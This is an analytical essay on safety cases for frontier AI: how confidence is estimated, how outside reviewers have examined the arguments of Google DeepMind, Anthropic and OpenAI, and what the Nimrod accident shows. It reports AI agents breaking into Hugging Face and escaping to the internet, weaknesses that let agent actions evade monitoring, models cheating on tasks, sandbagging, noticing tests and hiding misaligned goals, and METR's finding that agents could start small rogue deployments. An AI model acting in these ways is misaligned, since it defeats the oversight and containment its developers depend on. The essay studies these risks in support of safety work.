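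Any condition that a step depends on goes into a separate side-claim. For example, an argument that deals with dangers one by one fails if the developer's list leaves any out, so it needs a side-claim that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow only a few kinds of step, such as making a vague claim precise or dividing a claim into parts. This lets software check that the argument is connected and that every branch ends in evidence or an assumption. People still have to judge whether the evidence is good and the reasons are true, because these checks do not cover either.

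In a safety case, evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, such as "the new model scored 20% on a test of laboratory planning". That claim then supports a more useful one, such as "the new model cannot plan laboratory work". For the specialists, the measured claim is that 16 people answered "safe", and the useful claim is that the model is safe. The measured claim should be nearly certain because it only describes the evidence, but Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had an error even in this claim, because it counted a missing answer as a no.

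Most of the doubt usually lies in the step from the measured claim to the useful one. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) assesses the strength of that step with measures such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a panel would have said "safe" whether or not the system was safe, its verdict scores zero.

In dialectical examination, people challenge a safety case by trying to break its argument. They record their doubts as defeaters, and the writer must either answer each one or openly accept it. In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of these challengers come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

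Doubts that the writer of a safety case accepts become residual risks. The writer has to show that these are negligible, given their number, how likely each is to matter and how bad the result would be. Tens of minor warnings from a code-checking program may be tolerable, but hundreds would not be. For an AI model, a single doubt such as "it may be hiding an ability during tests" could, if true, lead to the worst harm the safety case considers, so that doubt is negligible only if it is extremely unlikely to be true.

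Bloomfield and Rushby accept a safety case when belief in it is indefeasible, a term from epistemology. It means that people have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. This standard is very demanding, though it requires less than certainty. It is hard to see how a developer could currently meet it for a language model, because the developer has to keep discovering by experiment what the model can do.

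### Carrying probabilities up an argument

Suppose a claim needs two subclaims, and we are 95% confident in each. In 1,000 such cases, each subclaim is false 50 times. If the two are never false in the same case, at least one of them is false in 100 cases, and both are true in 900. No other arrangement gives a worse result, so we can be at least 90% confident that both are true, without assuming anything about how they are connected. The general rule is

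doubt about a claim ≤ sum of the doubts about its subclaims.

The rule requires only that the subclaims together imply the claim. Sometimes either subclaim alone is enough, and the result is then very different.

| How errors in two 95% subclaims are related | Confidence if the claim needs both | Confidence if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 90% | 100% |
| They are independent | 90.25% | 99.75% |
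| They always occur together | 95% | 95% |

A shared error is harmful when either subclaim alone would be enough to support the claim, as with the developer's two arguments in the invented example. When the claim needs both subclaims, it is better for their errors to coincide, because there are then fewer situations in which at least one subclaim is wrong.

The four subclaims about the new model have doubts of 5%, 1%, 5% and 2%. These total 13%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 87%. Assuming the doubts are independent would raise this only to 87.6%. To guarantee 99.99% confidence, the four doubts could total no more than 0.01%.

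The calculation also shows the developer which work would raise the guarantee. If the developer measured the differences between the models more carefully and cut that doubt from 5% to 1%, the guarantee would rise to 91%. Asking 16 more people whether the model was safe would not change the guarantee until somebody worked out which subclaim their answers supported.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up doubts in this way, or multiplying confidences where the subclaims are independent, but by December 2025 they no longer recommended either method for general use. Calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim always gets a low figure. Both methods also treat every subclaim as another thing that can go wrong, even when the writer added it as extra support.

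In their newer method, Bloomfield and Rushby first ask why a claim has several subclaims. Some subclaims cover different circumstances, while others cover the same circumstance by different means, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code. In the second case, confidence in the claim can be higher than confidence in any one subclaim. Suppose that testing removes 80% of the concern about a program and code analysis removes 70%. Together they remove between 80% and 100% of it, depending on how much they overlap. The assessor still has to judge the overlap, and nobody has a good way to do so for two tests of an AI model that may miss the same faults.

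### Can the numbers be trusted?

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against using numbers. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, an assessment gave the plan a "fair chance", and people's different readings of that phrase contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers had a precise number, but it left out most of what they did not know.

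Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, are among the sceptics and worry that numbers convey a false sense of precision. They examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that each method could give an implausible answer. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice, because the inventors had mostly illustrated them instead of testing them.

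A plausible way of combining confidence in subclaims, such as averaging, can give the wrong answer. Suppose a case argues that a machine is safe because engineers have dealt with each of ten hazards. If confidence is 99% for nine hazards and zero for the tenth, the average is 89%, although nobody has dealt with the tenth hazard. Adding up the doubts instead correctly shows that the case guarantees no minimum level of confidence that the machine is safe.

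Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not affect their new method, Assurance 2.0. Other methods rely on the calculation for much of the work of judging an argument. In Assurance 2.0, people check that the logic is sound and answer the defeaters before they calculate. A case with an unaddressed hazard would fail before the calculation.

This is a good answer if people notice the gap. If nobody has listed a hazard, neither the logic check nor the calculation will reveal it unless a challenger thinks of it. Graydon and Holloway's complaint about testing also still stands. A method must at least survive the known counterexamples, but a record comparing calculated confidence with later failures would be much better evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby treat logic and challenge as the main criteria, and recommend calculation mainly for comparing costs with gains in confidence and for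 finding weak parts of an argument.

### A cyber case and a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues applied the earlier version of these calculations to AI. Their top claim was that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, and they supported it with two subclaims. The first was that the model, even without safeguards, would give no real help to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks. The second was that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. They worked from an existing template for arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

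Each bottom-level claim in such a safety case needs a probability, and many of these claims concern future events. Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi panel of language models instead of human experts. They thought outsiders would find it hard to trust a developer's subjective numbers, and that a panel of models would be easier to repeat and might be more transparent.

Repeating the procedure checks that nobody has invented or misreported the answers, but not that they are right. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably correlated, and a panel of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent judges. However, a developer can put thousands of test questions to a model more easily than to a person, so it could measure the panel's calibration far better than the 20 questions in Cooke's method allow, though only on questions with known answers.

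Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confidence in each of seven components affected confidence in the main claim of a small fragment of the case. To be 95% confident in that claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the confidences. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each component would guarantee only 65% overall, and 99.99% overall would require about 99.9986% in each. Barrett and colleagues expected that even 99.3% would be very hard to achieve, and that a complete case would be harder still.

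These figures depend on an argument in which every component must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better, and Bloomfield and Rushby also took this direction later that year. The difficulty would then lie in the overlap between arguments rather than the confidence in each component.

Barrett and colleagues found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case even when the numbers are not credible, because people have to say what would make a claim false. They also suggest choosing which defeaters to tackle first by considering how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to answer. In the small case above, the doubt about laboratory equipment is only 2%, but the developer might remove most of it in a day by restricting access, so it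 could reasonably do that before starting a month of tests on the new scaffold.

### Where the judgement goes

Strigini's review of engineering judgement found experts much better at spotting flaws than at estimating rare events. In a later position paper, he argued that a safety case largely redirects reliance on judgement towards questions on which we have better reason to trust it. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is adequate and whether each step of the argument holds.

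For the invented model, redirecting the 16 specialists' judgement helps because none of them has ever had useful feedback on whether a model is safe. They can get feedback on a narrower question, such as whether a better scaffold will raise the model's score on this test by more than ten points within three months. Each specialist can privately give a probability and check it three months later. The specialists are also good at searching for defeaters, and one who finds a real flaw in a test contributes more than 15 who report that they feel confident.

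Only some parts of the case improve in this way. The developer can measure the differences between the two models and enforce limits on tools, but nobody can measure whether the list of dangers is complete or get quick feedback on it. As better evidence reduces the other doubts, that one makes up a growing share of the total. If the developer cut the doubts about the old model, the changes and the conditions of use to 0.1% each, the case would still guarantee only 94.7%, and nearly all of the remaining doubt would concern dangers that people might have missed.

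A developer could also misuse the structure by asking sixteen people who all trust the resemblance to the old model about each of the four subclaims. If they all said yes every time, the case would seem to contain 64 separate judgements, even though every answer could depend on the same mistaken belief. The written reasons protect against this if somebody checks them for shared assumptions.

### Do safety cases suit AI?

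Buhl and colleagues were early advocates of the method. They argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers valued safety cases because they give a decision-maker an argument to assess instead of a collection of test results. Sketching a case for a future system also shows which evidence nobody yet knows how to produce. The Institute's researchers have since written sketches and templates, including the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used.

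Safety cases have always appealed partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that this is an argument by analogy and that the work on AI has left out what makes the analogy hold. In those industries, engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from early design until the system goes out of service. The case records how they identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce the risk, and keep monitoring what remains.

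Most safety cases for AI have come after the model is finished, when the developer is deciding whether to release it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They say a fuller case for AI would cover decisions such as whether to change the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and whether to build an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read. They also criticise details, such as the lack of an argument in the cyber template connecting the evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

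The objection is persuasive about the analogy. If hazard analysis and careful design explain why safety cases have helped elsewhere, that success is not evidence that a safety case without them would help. It is less clear that adding them would be enough. An engineer who learns that a turbine blade is too weak knows how to make a stronger one, whereas a developer who finds that a model deceives people can change the training but often cannot predict the result. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI work is new and that its tests are rigorous, and they propose closer cooperation between the two fields. Long use in other industries does not by itself show that safety cases prevented accidents there, because those industries also adopted many other safety measures.

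Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks that if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases, meaning ones strong enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. The necessary science does not exist yet, and a company that waited for it would fall behind its competitors. He also worries about what Feakins and colleagues report as bad "epistemic effects", because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for support and stop when they have enough. He would rather developers focus on collecting evidence about the risk.

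Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers have long known this danger as "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. In their view, a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly written cases. But knowing about the danger is not enough to prevent it. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found a bad safety case in an organisation with plenty of experience of safety cases.

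An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give several teams the same evidence about a model, with a serious flaw planted in it, then ask half to write a safety case and half to estimate the risk. If the teams writing safety cases missed the flaw more often, that would strongly support Greenblatt's argument. In the meantime, a developer can reduce the problem by asking one group to argue that the model is safe and another to look for ways it might be unsafe.

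### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI adopted a version of that idea after a series of failures. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

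OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The company wants structured safety documents to be required before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

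The guidelines cover three kinds of protection. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures:

- Alignment: staff and AI agents check the training data and remove opportunities to earn rewards by cheating. Staff track how often a model recognises a test, with limits that can block further progress. The automated graders never see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what it is thinking.
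- Containment: OpenAI hardens the isolated environments in which models run, has its own models attack them to find gaps, and keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misbehaviour and sends urgent alerts to someone on call. If nobody responds in time, the run stops automatically.

Any one of these three protections could support the claim on its own that a training run will do no harm outside the company, so the claim is most vulnerable to a cause that defeats all three at once. Skill at hacking is an obvious example, because a model that can escape its environment may also be able to evade its monitor. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,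 but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

The rules for people come closer to supplying the dissent that a unanimous panel lacks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says that someone who didn't write the case must write a dissent report looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report, and then senior leaders review the case, each with the power to veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If anyone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

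The dissent report can be valuable because other people can check the specific defeaters in it, even though an appointed critic's objection is weak evidence in itself. OpenAI's rule that a serious defeater stops training also gives the report a consequence that many safety arguments lack.

The vetoes help less than they might seem to, because the people who hold them could all make the same mistake. Suppose the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto, and each approves 30% of unsafe models, like the hypothetical experts. If they judged independently, all three would approve 2.7% of unsafe models. If there were also a 5% chance of an error that led all three to approve, the figure would be 7.6%. They read the same case and work for the same company, so a shared error is a serious possibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,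 would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management.

thezvi welcomed the guidelines and thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice. But he did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, which is the same weakness as the unprovable completeness of the developer's list in the small case. He would also count it as an incident when a model attempts something harmful and a safeguard stops it. That would be a sensible change, because blocked attempts are far more common than disasters and would show early that a claim about alignment was false.

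OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines and while it was still developing the framework to turn them into fixed rules. The guidelines meet part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because they apply during development and require changes to training as well as tests at the end. But as the Indian Express notes, they cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before public release. This is closer to a safety case that follows a system through its life, though a review at each stage is not yet a single argument that connects the stages.

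In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Listing the claims separately shows that the evidence for the third depends on the fourth, which a general verdict of "safe" would hide. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a record of internal use with no known attempts would be much weaker evidence that no model had tried.

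## What have outside reviewers found when they tested safety arguments?

Several outside reviews of safety arguments came before OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors. None of the AI reviews described here concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, but the reviewers found conclusions that went further than the reasons given for them. Some of the weakest reasons were claims that experts agreed or comparisons with something familiar.

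### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The case concerned scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad, and did not try to show that they were good.

The argument's conclusion follows if two claims are right. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it works in. The second is that tests indicated the model lacked one or the other.

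Barrett and colleagues published a review of this case in April 2026, using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more of them. Two reviewers then each took one branch of the argument, checked every step and criticised each other's work. The team also searched for counterexamples and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify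 its conclusion.

The review lists 20 defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its own paper. The company expected its conclusion to hold in the near future despite those ten, but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Some of the other defeaters concern what Google DeepMind was claiming. The safety case's main diagram stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the abstract said "almost certainly incapable" and the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs over a billion dollars, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. They also could not tell whether "internal" use meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has 185,000 employees. Nor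 could they tell whether the company had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be harsh if Google DeepMind meant it as research.

If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, Google DeepMind need only show that it lacks one of them. Barrett and colleagues argued that a model with only one might still cause severe harm, for example if its instructions already contained the information it would otherwise have had to work out. Google DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacked both abilities, and the tests would give much less confidence because doubt about either finding would weaken the conclusion.

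### An "expert consensus" from two sources

Google DeepMind labelled its support for the claim about situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two works. The first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, describes how a model might deceive its developers by reasoning about its own training. Barrett and colleagues accept that it supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it does not establish a minimum level or a way to measure one. The second, a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues, gives theoretical reasons why situational awareness matters. It also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it, but Google DeepMind left these out.

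The company cited three more papers on how much awareness a model would need. Two of them mainly measure situational awareness and suggest that it grows with model size. The third, which has the same lead author as the safety case, connects self-knowledge to purposeful action but only partly supports the threshold. The reviewers concluded that all these sources support, at most, the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

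Anthropic had at least asked 16 of its staff a question about Opus 4.6, whereas here the company inferred a consensus from papers on related questions. The researchers who wrote those papers might well agree that a model needs basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and the idea is plausible. But the company then tested its model against that threshold, so if the threshold is wrong, a reassuring result is much less useful.

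### Are AI systems like employees?

The claim that a model would need exceptional stealth depended on a comparison with people. The diagram stated that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and listed "threat modelling and examples" as support. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. Google DeepMind inferred from this that a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers called this an "intuitive analogy".

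The reviewers offered two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

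These examples refute the word "cannot", but only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital lost less than half of their billion-dollar threshold. Both events were also accidents, so nobody was trying to hide the faults. Since accidental faults do get through, a deliberate one seems unlikely to always need exceptional stealth, but two accidents can't show how much it would need. Companies also make enormous numbers of software changes without a disaster, so Google DeepMind could reasonably have claimed that ordinary oversight rarely lets severe harm through, but it would then have had to estimate how rarely.

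The comparison also assumes that AI systems will receive at least as much oversight as employees, and that they resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. The reviewers gave reasons to doubt both. Companies can save money by checking AI work less closely, and they tend to check less as their trust grows. AI systems act faster than people, can produce more than people can realistically review, and may have narrow skills that the people checking their work don't fully understand. Google DeepMind had listed several of these differences itself but had not resolved them.

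Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so one fault can affect them all. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a one in 1,000 chance of wanting to harm the company. The chance that even half of them want to is practically zero. With 1,000 copies of one model, each with the same individual risk, the chance that all of them are disposed to harm the company could be close to one in 1,000.

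It is also unclear whether oversight kept companies safe, because most employees do not want to harm their employer. Suppose two of a company's 100,000 employees would like to do it serious damage. If nothing has happened, either oversight stopped those two or they never tried. Google DeepMind's argument is about a model with bad aims, so the relevant record is how often oversight has stopped people who tried to cause harm. That record is much shorter than the history of ordinary employment. A developer could rely on the longer record by showing that its model was as well disposed as most employees, but Google DeepMind had designed its argument to avoid having to show that.

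### What the tests supported

The reviewers used the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio to weigh the test results. They published grades in words, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this work found the exercise valuable, though its outputs were "not directly useful".

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
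|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth, and the reviewers thought that only two gave its claim much support. A model could fail the others for reasons unrelated to stealth, such as poor planning. The reviewers treat two of these tests as weak evidence against the claim in one appendix and as largely uninformative about stealth in another, which shows how uncertain such grading is.

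Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Dependence between tests reduces their value in the same way as dependence between experts does.

The grades for the broad claims are weak because a model that has an ability can still fail a test of it. It might give up too early, use its tools badly, or fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The tests also mostly examined the model alone in a single session, but a model in real use may have a memory and other sources of information. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time and one with it would fail 50% of the time. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raise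 confidence that the model lacks situational awareness from 90% to about 94%.

### How much weight the review deserves

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving alignment, and for designing thoughtful tests and publishing them. They found the safety case more explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses than most public arguments for deploying advanced models. They regarded its gaps as typical of the field. Their criticism was possible only because the company published its argument, which let outsiders compare the "expert consensus" with its sources.

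Their review has limits too. They gave one round of comments on one published paper and did not see any hazard analysis the company had kept private, so analysis missing from the paper may exist elsewhere. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias, but people who do it will find objections to almost any safety case, so the number of objections means little by itself.

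Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also co-developed Assurance 2.0, and some of the review's complaints are that Google DeepMind did not follow its conventions. Those complaints deserve less weight than the finding that two important premises lacked the support the company had claimed for them. The reviewers meant their counter-cases to show only that the published argument had not ruled out severe harm from the model. They did not argue that the model would cause such harm.

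The third counter-case was about the organisation rather than the model. Barrett and colleagues argued that test results cannot justify deploying a potentially very harmful system without evidence about the people and procedures behind them, such as who controls changes and who has the authority to stop a deployment. A Royal Air Force accident shows how much such people and procedures can matter.

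### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team completed a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft only 18 months before the accident. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, this assumption reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise.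 Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Those 30 years included warnings. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that the Nimrod's design and later modifications had created a risk of fuel reaching pipes at 400 degrees. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. The air force also used its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement, so even a record without incidents would have come largely from younger aircraft doing lighter work.

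The record also weakened the search for hazards, a problem that the earlier examples of bad analogies do not show. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for ways it might catch fire, even though that search should have tested their belief. An AI developer could make the same mistake by designing its tests in the belief that models trained in its usual way are harmless.

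No one outside the project corrected the error either. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser on the safety case. But Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that the ministry's team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit it. The team also failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully. Haddon-Cave later warned of the "false comfort" in consensus and said safety meetings need someone at the back of the room who asks awkward questions. He recommended that the military rename its safety cases "risk cases".

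Such findings are easier to reach in hindsight. The investigators knew where the fire had started, and they could not show how many aircraft with equally careless safety cases never crashed. But this danger was not hard to foresee, since the hot pipes were part of the aircraft and fuel had leaked before.

### METR on Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review did not follow an accident, and METR had much better access than Google DeepMind's reviewers. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal critique of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

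Anthropic had described eight pathways by which sabotage by the model could lead to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research, and argued that each added little risk. METR agreed about five of them and mostly agreed about the other three. It also agreed with three of the four general claims the report relied on, but was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic's arguments about the three pathways on which METR only mostly agreed all relied on that assessment.

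METR's first reason for doubt was that the model could probably recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The second was that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. On METR's own tasks, for example, the reviewers found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although they used different software and checks for the two models. Cheating is much less serious than a coherent plan to cause harm, but an assessment that misses small problems may also miss larger ones.

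Anthropic also argued by analogy that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to the previous model, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR thought the differences in scale and training might well be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about its successor. It classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. Outsiders cannot judge the point, because METR relied partly on private information about the differences. When Anthropic checked the review before publication, METR reworded the objection to reveal less about those differences.

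Anthropic privately told METR that the company's experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had stated in its report. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

METR thought Anthropic had provided very limited evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since the main evidence was the survey of 16 staff. It also wanted Anthropic to restore a condition from the 2025 report that required revisiting the argument if another major AI developer started using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, so a conclusion based on Anthropic's safeguards might not apply there.

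Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original version. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know how reliable a developer's arguments are before outsiders have checked them.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of the model's clean record in public use. This resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod, but METR was open about relying on that record and kept listing weaknesses in the argument.

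### METR's study of four companies

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which gives the results of a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR made its own assessment rather than reviewing a developer's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

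In the study, METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the potential robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

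This sounds more worrying than METR's agreement two months earlier that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but the two are compatible because a small rogue deployment that people can shut down is far from a catastrophe. METR started from its own question, so it could also describe an intermediate danger that a developer might leave out of a report on whether catastrophe is likely. The danger was limited partly because the AI systems weren't capable enough, and that is likely to change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, which isn't direct evidence about ordinary internal use but makes METR's concern harder to dismiss.

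### How independent were the reviewers?

| Review | Access | Control over publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind | Public documents and one clarification | Google DeepMind could comment on a draft | Three months |
| Nimrod inquiry | 30 years of the aircraft's history | Haddon-Cave's report went to Parliament | Two years |
| METR on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique and private answers | Anthropic could redact or veto | Three weeks |
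| METR on four companies | Internal models and private information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report | February to May |

Among the AI reviews, the team with the least access had the most freedom to publish, while METR accepted restrictions in return for private information. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report on Opus 4.6 while the review was under way. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but people would have noticed that an announced review had never appeared.

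The companies in the later study had no veto, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. If six companies had joined and two had left because they expected unflattering findings, the public would have seen the same list of four. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. A criticism published despite these pressures is fairly strong evidence of a problem,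 but the absence of criticism is weaker evidence that there is none.

Independent reviewers can still share a developer's assumptions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the eight pathways were enough to cover the risk of sabotage. They may be right, but their agreement does not rule out a ninth pathway that both overlooked. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own list of routes to harm and compare it with the developer's. Their list included harm from ordinary human mistakes, which can occur without any scheming by the model.

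The two groups also differ about testing, so a developer that consulted only one would have missed the other's view. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, argued that behavioural tests alone can never give enough assurance for a decision with such high stakes. METR, which designs such tests, thought it was still possible to build ones that establish an upper limit on current models' abilities. Both may be right, since a test can show that today's model lacks an ability without showing that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

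A review's timing limits what it can achieve. Google DeepMind expected its safety case to cover immediate successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro for about four months. The review took three months and appeared eleven months after the safety case, so it could improve later cases but came too late to affect decisions that relied on this one. METR worked quickly enough to change Anthropic's report, but people were using Opus 4.6 before METR finished its review.

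## What can formal proof establish, and what does it leave to judgement?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case argued that behavioural tests alone can never give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. A formal proof avoids this limit because it covers every case that meets its assumptions.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. In one common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

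*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

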